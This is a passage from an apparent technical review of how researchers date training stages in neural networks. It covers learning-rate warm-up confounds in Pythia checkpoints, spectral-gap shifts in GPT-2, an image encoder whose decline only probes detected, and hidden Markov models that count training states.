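| Induction heads and several other circuits form | 1,000–5,000 | Earlier work cited by van der Wal and colleagues |
| Internal representations change fastest | About 2,000 | van der Wal and colleagues |

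Part of this agreement comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. There is no public checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so every change in that interval, including the end of warm-up, first appears at step 2,000. Two events could occur at steps that differ by almost a factor of two and still be dated to the same checkpoint.

The temporary dip below chance described in *Copying Before Suppression* reaches its lowest point at step 2,000 in the public checkpoints of a 160-million-weight model. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, retrained that model with checkpoints every 50 steps up to step 3,000, and the lowest point came at step 2,850. The 850-step difference can't be attributed to checkpoint spacing alone, because the new run also used a different seed and lasted only 10,000 steps, and its documentation gives no warm-up length.

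### A peak that the schedule can produce

The last row of the table is the clearest case of a possible schedule effect. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic tasks at successive checkpoints and measured the angle between each probe and the next. The angle grows until about step 1,000, stays high until about step 10,000 and then declines. They note that the angle roughly follows the learning rate.

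The checkpoint spacing makes the resemblance stronger. Count a step at half the peak rate as half a step, and assume that the rate rises in a straight line during warm-up. The distance the network can travel between neighbouring public checkpoints is then:

| Interval | Equivalent steps at the peak rate |
|---|---|
| 256–512 | 69 |
| 512–1,000 | 258 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 935 |
| 9,000–10,000 | 992 |
| 142,000–143,000 | About 100 |

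A network that changed at a constant rate per unit of distance would show a similar rise, plateau and decline even if it had no stages. Dividing each angle by the distance travelled would be a simple first correction, but large angles no longer grow in proportion to distance.

The schedule is a weaker explanation for the accuracy and probe scores. A higher learning rate can make a model learn grammar sooner, but the model has to learn it from the data. The schedule could still have determined when these scores began to rise.

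### Why more seeds don't settle it

All the PolyPythias runs of a given size share hyperparameters, including the schedule, so a boundary caused by the end of warm-up should appear at the same step in every seed. Close agreement between seeds therefore fits both explanations. Comparing model sizes doesn't help much either, because the warm-up length and checkpoint steps are the same for every size. Across the five sizes, the average correlation is 0.99 for the probe accuracy curves and 0.94 for the curves of the angle between probes.

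McEntire's runs have the same problem. McEntire trained GPT-2 124M and Qwen 2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps, using five seeds for each model and a learning rate with a 100-step warm-up and cosine decay. Every 50 steps, McEntire compared the model's activations on 100 fixed sentences with those from the previous checkpoint, and labelled training chaotic, transitional or stable based on how similar they were. A smaller learning rate makes neighbouring checkpoints more alike, so the decay alone pushes a run towards the stable label.

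McEntire reports that phase boundaries are identical across seeds to within 50 steps. The detailed results support this only for the boundary between chaotic and transitional training. The number of stable checkpoints in GPT-2 has a standard deviation of 3.2 across seeds, or about 160 steps, so the start of the stable period probably varies more.

### Halving the warm-up

A direct test changes the warm-up length and keeps everything else the same. Halving it from 1,430 to 715 steps should have different effects depending on what sets a boundary's date:

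- If the end of warm-up causes the boundary, the date should move from about 1,430 to about 715.
- If the total distance travelled sets the date, a boundary at step 1,000 should move to about 707, and one at step 2,000 to about 1,640.
- If the amount of text seen sets the date, it should stay where it was.

He and colleagues ran this test on a model with 31 million weights, trained on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. They studied the readout, the matrix that turns the network's last hidden state into a score for each token. To date its development, they measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints and looked for a period when several were large together. They estimated how often the peaks would line up by chance by shifting each measure in time independently. But a schedule that made all six peak together would also make them line up more often than chance, so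 the warm-up test is needed to separate the two explanations.

Halving the warm-up did not change the timing of the readout. This is good evidence that the timing is not tied to the end of warm-up, since it should then have moved by a factor of two. It is weaker evidence against a small effect, because He and colleagues trained only one model per setting and fitted their analysis to 16 checkpoints.

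Raising the learning rate for the readout alone made the readout develop earlier, with little effect on the final loss. A shorter warm-up also raises the rate during the first 1,430 steps, so it should make the readout develop slightly earlier too. The checkpoints may have been too far apart to show such a small shift.

The sharp rise in Pythia-1B's subject-verb accuracy by step 2,000 may partly reflect the readout learning to use information the hidden states already contained. At step 1,000, the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues passed the same hidden state through the finished model's readout, "are" was more probable than "is". The loss, the path of the outputs and most behavioural scores all depend on the readout, so their dates could agree because of this one change in the network rather than several separate ones.

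The other studies in the table of Pythia dates rely on runs that share one warm-up length, so they can't show whether their dates would change if the warm-up length did. Induction heads formed at a constant learning rate in the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, so they don't need a learning-rate schedule to appear, though their date in Pythia could still depend on one.

### Moving the decay

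Learning-rate decay is an unlikely cause of Pythia's early stage boundaries. If the cosine decay starts at the end of warm-up, the learning rate is still 99% of its peak at step 10,000. By step 100,000 it has fallen to about 29%, so decay is harder to rule out as a cause of later boundaries.

A cosine learning-rate schedule changes gradually, so it has no single step to compare with a stage boundary. A schedule with sudden cuts is easier to test. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026), a study of two-phase dynamics in language models, cuts the learning rate tenfold at 50% and 75% of training in some of its GPT-2 runs. In a run of 20,400 steps, the cuts come at steps 10,200 and 15,300. If a boundary appeared at either step, a second run with the cuts at different steps would be needed to test whether the cut caused it.

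Branching two runs from one checkpoint takes less compute than training both from the start. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) trains a model of 210 million weights for 26,400 steps and varies only the final learning-rate decay, so all branches start from the same weights. A researcher could test whether the decay causes a stage boundary by adding a branch that keeps the rate constant. If the boundary appears only in the decaying branches, the decay caused it. The study compares its branches by how well they predict held-out text and does not date any stages, so it provides only the design for this test.

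*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) uses a similar design to study warm-up. It varies the length of the warm-up in Llama-style models and then holds the learning rate constant. It measures only validation loss. Adding a decay at the end largely preserves the ranking of the warm-ups. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) found that 500 warm-up steps gave a lower validation loss than 100 or none. Warm-up length can therefore affect the loss curve long after the warm-up has ended.

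Pythia's two public releases also allow a partial test of learning-rate decay without new training. The learning rate of the two largest models fell to zero in the first release and to 10% of its peak in the second. Biderman and colleagues reran their own analyses on the new models and found no significant change, but those analyses did not date training stages. Running the same detectors on both releases would show whether late stage boundaries move, though the second release also changed the implementation of attention.

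### Repeated data

Biderman and colleagues also trained Pythia models on a deduplicated version of the data. This version has 207 billion tokens, so training starts to repeat text at about step 98,700. The standard models train on almost no text twice. Both sets of models follow the same schedules, so a boundary near step 98,700 in only the deduplicated models would suggest that repetition caused it. Van der Wal and colleagues used the standard data, so repetition can't explain the last change of hidden Markov state in their runs, near step 100,000.

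### The data switch in GPT-2

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, reports a boundary in GPT-2 124M close to step 17,800, when the training text changed from FineWeb to OpenWebText, two collections of web pages. To locate the boundary, Xu takes ten successive weight changes, each covering 200 steps, and calculates their singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the weights' movement lies along each of ten directions. The leading gap is at the position k where σₖ/σₖ₊₁ is largest. It is at position 3 up to step 17,800 and position 2 afterwards. Xu calls such a shift a phase transition.

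Xu (2026) reports in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* that when the data changed in the same run, the learning rate also went from a cosine schedule to a constant 0.00003, and training moved to a different kind of hardware. Xu describes no GPT-2 run in which only one of these changed, so the shift can't be attributed to the data alone.

A change in learning rate can move the leading gap by itself. Suppose the ten weight changes in the window are all at right angles to each other, and those after the learning rate switches are twice as long as those before. The singular values then equal the lengths. When the window contains three changes from after the switch, σ₁ to σ₃ are twice the rest, so the leading gap is at position 3. As the window slides forward, the gap moves from position 1 to position 9, even though the weight changes stay at right angles. The effect ends once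 the window has passed the switch, so it can't explain a lasting move from 3 to 2, but it could account for unusual values over the first 2,000 steps or so.

The reported positions also depend on how the gap is defined. In the second paper, the largest-ratio rule puts the gap at position 1 or 2, depending on the period, but the ratio at position 3 correlates best with the loss. The move from 3 to 2 is therefore less certain than the change in the signal.

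That change showed up clearly in the validation loss, which fell by 0.129, from 3.291 to 3.162, between steps 17,600 and 17,800. It had fallen by only 0.042 over the previous 3,800 steps. A drop that sudden may partly reflect a change in the validation text. Two detectors applied to the ratio σ₃/σ₄ gave step 18,000 and a third gave 18,200. All these steps are within a factor of 1.03 of each other, closer than either match between the LLC and ED in the small language model. A researcher changing the set-up can evidently produce agreement this close.

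The lead and lag are less informative. With a window of 10 weight changes, the loss leads the gap by one checkpoint. With 20 they move together, and with 30 the gap leads by two. Xu attributes this to the longer history in larger windows, but the comparison also switches from σ₃/σ₄ at 10 to σ₁/σ₂ at 20 and 30. A window of 30 also covers 6,000 steps, so dating it by its start instead of its end would move the gap's date by far more than the 400-step lead.

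Xu also calculated the signal separately for eight groups of weights, including early attention layers, late feed-forward layers and the embeddings. In seven groups the signal lagged the loss by one checkpoint, and in the eighth by two. An outside event should affect all parts of a network at about the same time, as it did here. The induction circuit, by contrast, developed in a definite order, with different heads changing thousands of steps apart. Measuring parts of the network separately can therefore help distinguish outside events from real stages, although a real stage could also involve the whole network.

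A cleaner experiment would branch from the checkpoint at step 17,600 and change the data in one branch, the learning rate in another, and both in a third, all on the same hardware. A branch with no changes would be the control. Researchers should also check whether the signal differs between the two texts when the weights are the same. *Spectral Lens* (2026) does a similar check, comparing 1,024 stretches of text from each of two FineWeb samples before combining their results.

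### Rewinding past a loss spike

Two of the PolyPythias runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. In both, the largest singular values of the weights grew and spread further apart, then the spread fell sharply as accuracy dropped. The weights, loss and benchmark scores all changed in the same part of training, but the network was losing abilities.

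Van der Wal and colleagues found that the weight statistics of both runs had begun to differ from those of the other seeds long before accuracy fell. The loss spike may therefore have been another symptom of an earlier problem rather than the original cause.

To separate these possibilities, a researcher can rewind to a checkpoint before the spike, restart training without the batches that came just before the spike, and compare the new branch with the original. If the spike and the boundary both disappear, the spike caused the boundary. If only the spike disappears, the boundary has another cause. If the spike returns on different data, the problem was probably already in the weights. Van der Wal and colleagues instead compared the two runs with runs from other seeds, which also differ in starting weights and data order.

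Developers already rewind training runs for practical reasons. According to Biderman and colleagues, the team that trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, rewound the run when training diverged and skipped the text responsible. The exact changes to the data order are undocumented, so they would be hard to rule out as a cause of stage changes in BLOOM. If developers kept the abandoned branch and its checkpoints, researchers could compare the two branches to test whether skipping the text affected the stages.

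## An image encoder whose decline only the probes detected

In two PolyPythias runs, the loss spiked around the time the models lost abilities, but a network can also lose something it has learned while its loss keeps improving. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) reports this in small image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The encoders trained without labels, and researchers usually track such training with the loss and statistics of the features. Kakati used synthetic images with known contents, so it was possible to check what each encoder had kept.

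### Images with known factors

The generator simulates a particle entering a detector with four layers and draws the energy left in each layer as a 64 × 64 image. The expected pattern depends on the particle's energy and two shape coordinates, z₁ and z₂, which set the depth at which the deposits peak and how broad the peak is. The generator then samples 100 points per layer from this pattern, which makes the image grainy.

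Each training example is a pair of images with the same three factors but different random points. The training method, LeJEPA, passes the features through a small network called a projector and computes a loss with two parts. One part penalizes differences between the projector's outputs for the two images. The other, SIGReg, penalizes outputs whose distribution is far from a standard normal, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same output. Because the two images share all three factors, discarding any of them would not obviously lower the loss.

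An epoch here means 500 steps on newly generated images, so the encoder never trains on the same image twice. A default run lasts 300 epochs, or 150,000 steps, and saves a checkpoint every ten epochs after epoch 20.

At each checkpoint, Kakati uses a ridge regression (a linear fit that penalises large coefficients) to predict z₁, z₂ and the logarithm of the energy from the frozen features. The probe score, called readability, is the average R² (the share of variance predicted) on 2,000 images not used in the fit.

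A run counts as declining if its readability ends at least 0.07 below its peak, ignoring the first 20 epochs. The onset is the first checkpoint after the peak at which readability has fallen by at least a fifth of the total drop. For example, if a run peaks at 0.97 and ends at 0.77, its onset is the first checkpoint after the peak with a readability of 0.93 or less. The rule uses the final value, so it can date a decline only after training ends. Kakati chose the rule after inspecting the curves of 131 runs, then applied it unchanged to 16 later ones.

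### What the other signals did

The probe score fell by between 0.14 and 0.28 in nine of the ten default runs. Across the 28 declining runs in a wider comparison, the median peak was 0.97 and the median final score was 0.77. An untrained encoder scores 0.56, so a typical run lost about half of what training had added. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling overall and the effective rank rose.

Researchers often track the effective rank of a network's features because a fall can reveal collapse, in which the features come to vary along only a few directions. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed the version used here. Kakati tracked it along with ten other signals. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested effective rank and six of those signals on 260 vision models.

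| Signal | What it measures | How declining runs scored after onset | Most declines caught on time, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Disagreement within pairs, plus SIGReg | Mixed | 4 |
| SIGReg | Distance from a normal distribution | Better | 9 |
| Feature standard deviation | Spread of the features | Better | 4 |
| LiDAR | Effective rank of differences between groups of images | Better | 3 |
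| RankMe | Effective rank of the features | Better | 6 |
| α-ReQ | How steeply variance falls from one direction to the next | Worse | 9 |
| NE-Sum | Total variance divided by the largest variance | Better | 4 |
| κ | Largest singular value divided by the smallest | Mixed | 5 |
| Self-Cluster | How tightly images bunch together | Better | 2 |
| Diffusion spectral entropy | Entropy of a matrix of similarities between images | Better | 2 |
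| TwoNN | Intrinsic dimension | Better | 9 |

The declining runs looked better than the others on eight of the eleven signals at every checkpoint after the onset. This comparison has two weaknesses. Runs without a decline have no onset, so Kakati aligned them at epoch 100, near the median onset of the declining runs. Six of the eight results stay the same from 40 epochs after the onset onward if that point is moved anywhere between epochs 50 and 160. The groups also differ in the shapes they trained on. The default distribution of shapes was used in 19 of the 25 declining runs and 4 of the 10 others.

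The results for choosing a checkpoint don't depend on that comparison. In all 28 declining runs, the checkpoint with the lowest loss and the one with the highest RankMe both came at or after the onset. Readability at either one was a median of 0.21 lower than at the best checkpoint, the same shortfall as at the last checkpoint.

### Three kinds of alarm

A signal could still reveal the decline through a change in its behaviour, even if it kept improving. Kakati tested this with three standard changepoint methods. Each updates a number at every checkpoint from an input v, scaled by its normal variation:

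- CUSUM: S becomes max(0, S + v − 0.5), with a second total for movements in the opposite direction
- EWMA: A becomes 0.2v + 0.8A
- Page–Hinkley: M becomes M + v − 0.5, and the method reports how far M is above its lowest value or below its highest, whichever is larger

For CUSUM and EWMA, v is the change since the last checkpoint. A single change of two units gives a CUSUM total of 1.5 and an EWMA average of 0.4. Three such changes in a row give 4.5 and 0.98, so both methods respond more strongly to a lasting change than to a brief one. For Page–Hinkley, v follows the level of the signal. Page–Hinkley's output grows even when v stays at zero, reaching 14 after 28 checkpoints, so its threshold must be set using runs of the same length.

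The thresholds were 1.1 times the highest value in control runs, which used a distribution of shapes that led to no declines. In one version of the test, Kakati scaled each signal by its own behaviour in epochs 30–60. Seven of the 26 onsets fell in that period, so the baseline included part of the decline. A second version avoided this by comparing each run with the typical change in the control runs at the same epoch.

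An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset. The best pairings of signal and method caught 9 of the 26 declines. TwoNN also gave false alarms in six or seven of the 13 runs without a decline, depending on how Kakati estimated it, and α-ReQ gave them in five. SIGReg with EWMA did best, with two false alarms.

Even that result is optimistic. SIGReg's nine successes are the highest count among at least 150 combinations of signal, method and scaling that the audit covered, counting the different versions of each metric. Six of the nine came from runs with a wider projector, which the audit cut off at epoch 150. In such a run, one alarm at a random checkpoint would be timely about 23% of the time, compared with 11% in a full 300-epoch run.

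### How effective rank can rise as content disappears

RankMe starts from the singular values of the table of features, one for each direction. It divides each by their sum to get a share p_k, then computes

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

This is close to the spectral entropy from the grokking experiments, which used shares of variance instead. The invented spectrum below shows what the formula leaves out.

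| Direction | Singular value before | Singular value after |
|---|---|---|
| Average feature vector, the same for every image | 12 | 6 |
| First combination of factors | 3 | 3 |
| Second combination of factors | 3 | 3 |
| Third combination before, random noise after | 2 | 3 |
| **RankMe** | **3.02** | **3.79** |

The third combination has disappeared, so no probe could recover it from these features. RankMe rises anyway because the singular values have become more even. Most of the rise comes from the average vector shrinking, but RankMe would still rise from 2.95 to 3.00 if we subtracted that vector first.

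Kakati's encoders showed both effects. The average vector was the largest direction, and its share fell during training. RankMe rose in all 13 declining runs chosen for closer checks, and it still rose in 11 of them when the average was subtracted. The table shows that effective rank can't rule out noise having replaced the lost factor in those runs, but it doesn't establish that this happened.

Garrido and colleagues had already said that high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advised using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method. Kakati mostly follows that advice, but RankMe still gives higher scores to the wrong checkpoints within a run.

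### The mistake that made LiDAR work

LiDAR, a measure defined by Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) in *LiDAR*, is meant to ignore variation that doesn't help with the training task. It treats several altered versions of each image as a group and uses two matrices, B for how the group averages differ and W for how features vary within a group. LiDAR is the effective rank of W^(−1/2) B W^(−1/2), except that the shares come from the eigenvalues. A direction counts for more if it separates the groups well and features vary little along it within each group.

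Each group should contain images made in the same way as the training pairs, with energy and shape both fixed. In Kakati's first evaluation, the images in each group mistakenly had the same energy but different shapes. With these groups, CUSUM and EWMA detected 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm in the other 13 runs. With the correct groups, they detected at most one decline.

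The mistake worked because the groups now differed mainly in energy, so LiDAR's largest eigenvalue tracked how well the features expressed energy. When the decline weakened that direction, the remaining eigenvalues took a larger share and the effective rank rose. For example, if the largest eigenvalue has 80% of the total and ten others split the rest equally, LiDAR is about 2.6. If the largest share falls to 50%, LiDAR rises to 6.3.

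Kakati supported this explanation by adding noise to the features of 21 runs that had not declined. Noise along the direction used to read energy set off timely CUSUM alarms in 12 to 14 of them, while noise along the shape direction set off none.

Building these groups requires knowing which factor is energy and which are shape, and being able to change one without the other. Nobody has that control over everything an encoder might learn from ordinary photographs. The accidental version is therefore closer to a probe than to a label-free signal. It also rises during the decline, so someone using it as a quality score would mistake the decline for improvement. Using it this way selected a checkpoint at or after the onset in all 28 declining runs.

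Controlling the factors in an image doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. Kakati (2026), in *Shared Is Not Enough*, redrew only the shape in an image and measured how far the features moved. In encoders trained by a different method, movement and readability both rose as the network used for prediction grew. But across training methods, encoders with similar movement could differ clearly in readability.

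### Could the probe be at fault?

A ridge regression can miss information that a more flexible probe would find, so Kakati also tried a small neural network, an attention probe, and regressions on individual parts of the image. All of them showed the decline in the 13 runs. On 2,000 new images, the average R² for shape changed by less than 0.02 for the ridge regression and both neural probes.

Probe noise is also unlikely to explain the declines because they are so consistent. In 55 of 56 declines across all the runs, the encoder lost almost the same combination of z₁, z₂ and energy. Two other combinations stayed almost perfectly readable in the runs chosen for closer checks. Ten masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, trained on the same pictures and ended training at their peak readability.

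Varying the training setup partly explains the decline. No run declined when the shapes in a pair were only partly correlated, so the decline depends on how the pairs are made. Learning-rate decay isn't necessary, since two of three runs with a constant learning rate declined. Weight decay isn't necessary either, since one of three runs declined without it. With SIGReg at the weight LeJEPA recommends, three of ten runs declined.

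Kakati doesn't claim to have found the cause, or to have shown that the information is gone from the features. The factors became harder to read with all the probes tried, but another readout might recover them. The evidence comes from one image generator, small encoders and a simplified version of LeJEPA. These signals were tested with only three changepoint methods, using thresholds from a different shape distribution, so the decline might still be detectable from them.

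### Similar declines on photographs

Researchers can't list everything an encoder should know about real images, but they can test it on labelled tasks. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that encoders trained with each of 16 methods got worse late in training at segmentation, which labels each part of an image. In their main example, the loss converged and accuracy at classifying whole images kept improving. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the same split in a model with 6.7 billion weights, whose segmentation declined after about 200,000 steps.

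Dai and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two scores rank the checkpoints identically and −1 if they rank them in reverse. The average τ with segmentation quality was −0.08 for RankMe and −0.30 for LiDAR. Computing RankMe and LiDAR on features for parts of images raised these averages to 0.24 and 0.33.

A new label-free score, which combines effective rank with how well the features separate into clusters, had an average τ of 0.57, so Kakati's result doesn't mean that every label-free signal must fail. But the new score had a τ of 0.00 for one method, DINO, on one dataset. It also weights its two parts by their variation over all checkpoints, so in this form it can help choose a checkpoint after training but can't detect a decline during training.

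### A signal that moved before the loss

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, reports a more favourable case. Yang fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to an encoder's outputs without letting the fit affect the encoder. The clusters share a precision β, the inverse of their variance. If all their centres start at the average output, they stay together until β exceeds

β_c = 1 / λ_max

where λ_max is the variance of the outputs along their widest direction. The signal is the ratio β/β_c, which needs no labels.

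Yang trained encoders with DINO, in which a student network learns to match a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. In one experiment, Yang disturbed training partway through and compared the result with an undisturbed run from the same checkpoint. After 25 steps with smaller batches, the logarithm of the ratio was 6.98, compared with 6.48 in the undisturbed run. The losses were 6.869 and 6.809, a difference within the usual noise between batches. When Yang removed the averaging from the teacher, the logarithm rose by 1.90 in one step.

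In runs disturbed from the start, the ratio diverged from the healthy run's at epoch 2. A measure of how well the clusters matched the true classes diverged eight epochs later. One of these runs, which lacked a setting that sharpens the teacher's outputs, ended at about 25% on that measure, compared with 55% for the healthy run. In another, which used smaller batches, the ratio diverged just as early, but the run ended at about 70%. An early difference in the ratio therefore doesn't show whether a run is getting better or worse.

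Each condition had only one seed, and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing the results. Without more seeds, nobody can tell how often two healthy runs would differ by half a unit. Someone watching a real run would also have no healthy copy to compare it with.

The ratio might miss a decline like the one in Kakati's encoders. Yang's disturbances changed the training procedure for the whole network, while Kakati's encoders lost one weakly expressed combination of factors. Such a loss can leave the variance along the widest direction unchanged. Since β_c depends only on that variance, the ratio would then change only if the fitted precision β did.

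## Combining many signals, and how many stages result

In Kakati's image encoders, the best pairings of one label-free signal with one changepoint method caught only 9 of 26 declines in time. When single signals are weak, one option is to combine many of them before looking for boundaries. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a hidden Markov model (HMM), which assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of unseen states. A change of state counts as a stage boundary.

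### From weight statistics to a map of training

The method has five steps:

1. Compute 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint. Nine describe how the weights and biases are spread out, such as their variance and the L2 norm, a measure of their overall size. The other five describe how each layer transforms its input, such as the average singular value of the weight matrices.
2. Standardise each statistic within a run by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that large quantities don't dominate.
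3. Fit one HMM to runs with many different seeds.
4. Repeat the fit with different numbers of states and choose the number that scores best on a held-out fifth of the runs.
5. Draw the states as points and the transitions as arrows, leaving out any transition that no run makes.

The HMM assumes that each state k produces statistics from a normal distribution with its own mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, and that the next state depends only on the current one. If z_t is the list of standardised statistics at checkpoint t and s_t is the state, the joint probability of a run and its states is the product over t of

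p(s_t | s_{t−1}) · Normal(z_t; μ_{s_t}, Σ_{s_t})

The fitting procedure, called Baum–Welch, alternates between estimating each checkpoint's state and updating the means, covariances and transition probabilities.

All 14 statistics share one list of boundaries, so nobody has to choose a tolerance window. However, the list can't show whether one statistic changes before another. The fit doesn't use the loss, the accuracy or the network's outputs, so it is fair to compare the boundaries with them afterwards.

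### What the maps look like

Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks on each of four tasks: modular addition, sparse parities (finding which 3 of 40 bits determine the answer), and the CIFAR-100 and MNIST image-classification tasks. They also made training more stable on modular addition and less stable on CIFAR-100.

| Task | Map | R² for convergence time | States, 14 statistics | States, L2 norm only |
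|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Forks | 0.977 | 6 | 15 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | Line | 0.514 | 3 | 5 |
| Sparse parities | Forks | 0.961 | 6 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Line | 0.094 | 5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | Forks | 0.905 | 5 | 15 |
| MNIST | Line | 0.049 | 6 | 11 |

Runs take different routes through a forked map. On modular addition, the fastest runs go straight from the starting state to the low-loss state, while slower ones pass through one or two others. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to converge later. The L2 norm falls by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route, and by 0.59 or 2.08 on the two slower routes out of the starting state.

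The forks depend on the training set-up as well as the task. Adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches turned the modular addition map into a line, and the networks converged about 30 times faster. Removing batch normalisation and residual connections, which both make training smoother, produced a fork on CIFAR-100.

The R² column shows how well the share of time spent in each state explains when a run's validation accuracy crosses a threshold. High values are partly built in, because if the last state began exactly when accuracy crossed the threshold, the time spent in that state would determine the crossing step. They are therefore better evidence that the HMM boundaries move with accuracy from seed to seed than that detours cause delays. On ordinary CIFAR-100, the R² of 0.094 is about what random durations would give with five states and 40 runs. Runs that change state earlier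 there don't tend to converge earlier, though convergence times also vary less between seeds.

Some changes appear in only one kind of signal. On modular addition, the training loss falls almost to zero while the run is still in the HMM's starting state, so the HMM has no boundary for memorisation, though a loss detector would probably place one there. In five public BERT runs from MultiBERTs, the training loss falls at about the same rate, but the average weight follows two different routes to nearly the same final value, and the HMM gives the routes different states.

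### What an extra state costs

Hu and colleagues choose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log L + p log N

L is the likelihood of the data, p is the number of fitted parameters, and N is the number of observations. The preferred model has the lowest value, so an extra state has to improve the fit by more than the penalty for its added parameters.

BIC penalizes every added parameter, which helps explain why the full HMM has 3 to 6 states and the one fitted to the L2 norm alone has 5 to 15. With 14 statistics, each state needs 14 means and 105 variances and covariances. Going from five states to six adds these 119 parameters plus 11 for transitions and starting probabilities, for a total of 130. With one statistic, the same step adds only 13. A sixth state in the full HMM therefore has to improve the fit much more to offset the penalty, so the smaller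 count isn't evidence that some of the boundaries found from the L2 norm alone are false.

An HMM can also find states in a run that has no stages. If every statistic drifted steadily from one value to another, a five-state HMM would fit best by cutting the drift into five equal slices, and the map of transitions between states would be a straight line. On CIFAR-100, where the L1 and L2 norms rise at every transition, some of the five states could be such slices.

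### Five states in Pythia

Van der Wal and colleagues used five states for every model size in their PolyPythias runs so that they could compare the maps. Five was close to the BIC optimum for each size, but using the same number throughout was their choice, not a separate finding for each model. The table gives the average step of each transition, excluding the two outlier runs at 410 million weights.

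| Weights | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 | 3,500 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 | 2,600 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 | 3,300 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 | 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 | 24,100 |

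According to the paper's text, the second and third transitions fall between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which doesn't match these figures. At the four smaller model sizes, runs with different seeds change state at nearly the same steps, as one would also expect from their shared learning-rate schedule. The 410-million-weight runs agree much less on when the changes happen.

Nearly all the maps are straight lines, meaning that every run passes through the same states in the same order. The only forks come from seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model size, the two runs with loss spikes, which skip one of the usual states and later return to earlier ones. At this size, the time spent in each state explains 99% of the variance in final accuracy across the ten runs, but with five states, random durations would explain about 44% on average. Predicting final accuracy reliably also required at least 120,000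 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late for an early warning.

The smallest model's stage boundaries look like divisions of a gradual drift into nearly equal parts, since the four states after the first transition last 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. This interpretation assumes that the drift was still present in the statistics after standardisation. The paper describes standardising each checkpoint's statistics across seeds, which could mean that it removed whatever the seeds had in common. But the seeds would then have been unlikely to change state together. The larger models' boundaries are less evenly spaced, so gradual drift is a weaker explanation for them.

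Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same text, either in random order or sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by variety of verbs. They then fitted one HMM to the runs of the 14-million-weight model from all four orders.

Every data order led to the same sequence of five states, but the time spent in each state differed. Sorting by frequency lengthened one middle state, and the other two sorted orders lengthened a later one. All the runs used the same learning-rate schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain why the states began and ended at different times under different orders. The cause could still be the type of text rather than its difficulty. Sorting by frequency, for example, puts much of the computer code early in training. Fitting a single HMM to all the runs also favours shared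 states, because a state found under only one order would have to improve the fit enough to justify its own 130 parameters.

Elgaar and Amiri tried 1 to 20 states, and five scored best under both BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC). AIC's penalty per parameter is 2, compared with log N for BIC, so AIC usually leads to more states. If their 12 runs had Pythia's usual 154 checkpoints each, a sixth state would add 260 to the penalty under AIC and about 978 under BIC. Cutting one steady drift into six slices instead of five would improve the fit term by about 2 · 1,848 · log(6/5) ≈ 674, enough to outweigh the added penalty under AIC but not under BIC. The agreement on five is therefore some evidence that the states are not just slices of a steady drift, unless noise in the statistics hid the benefit of finer slices.

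### Why detectors disagree on the count

Most detectors have a setting that controls how small a change can be and still count. For the LLC, this is the slope tolerance. In the regression transformer, the usual tolerance gives five stages, and a looser one adds four near-plateaus, bringing the total to nine. These extra divisions are called substages.

Including substages can turn an apparent disagreement between signals into a match, though a longer list of boundaries also produces more matches by chance. For example, the Hessian turning point at step 20,000 is a factor of 2 from the nearest LLC boundary, but only a factor of 1.15 from the near-plateau at step 23,000. Publishing the tolerance at which each boundary first appears would let readers compare two detectors at a similar level of detail.

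Even with fixed settings, the number of stages can vary between seeds. The small language model's last stage split further in three of five runs. Hoogland and colleagues also saw signs of a possible split in the main run, but drew no conclusion because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training. "Five or more stages" would describe these runs better than "five stages".

In changepoint methods, the corresponding setting is a penalty for each boundary. Take a curve of 100 checkpoints that stays at 0 for 40 checkpoints, at 4 for the next 40 and at 5 for the last 20. The method fits a flat line to each segment and adds up the squared errors:

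| Boundaries | Squared error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464.0 | – |
| After checkpoint 40 | 13.3 | 450.7 |
| After checkpoints 40 and 80 | 0 | 13.3 |

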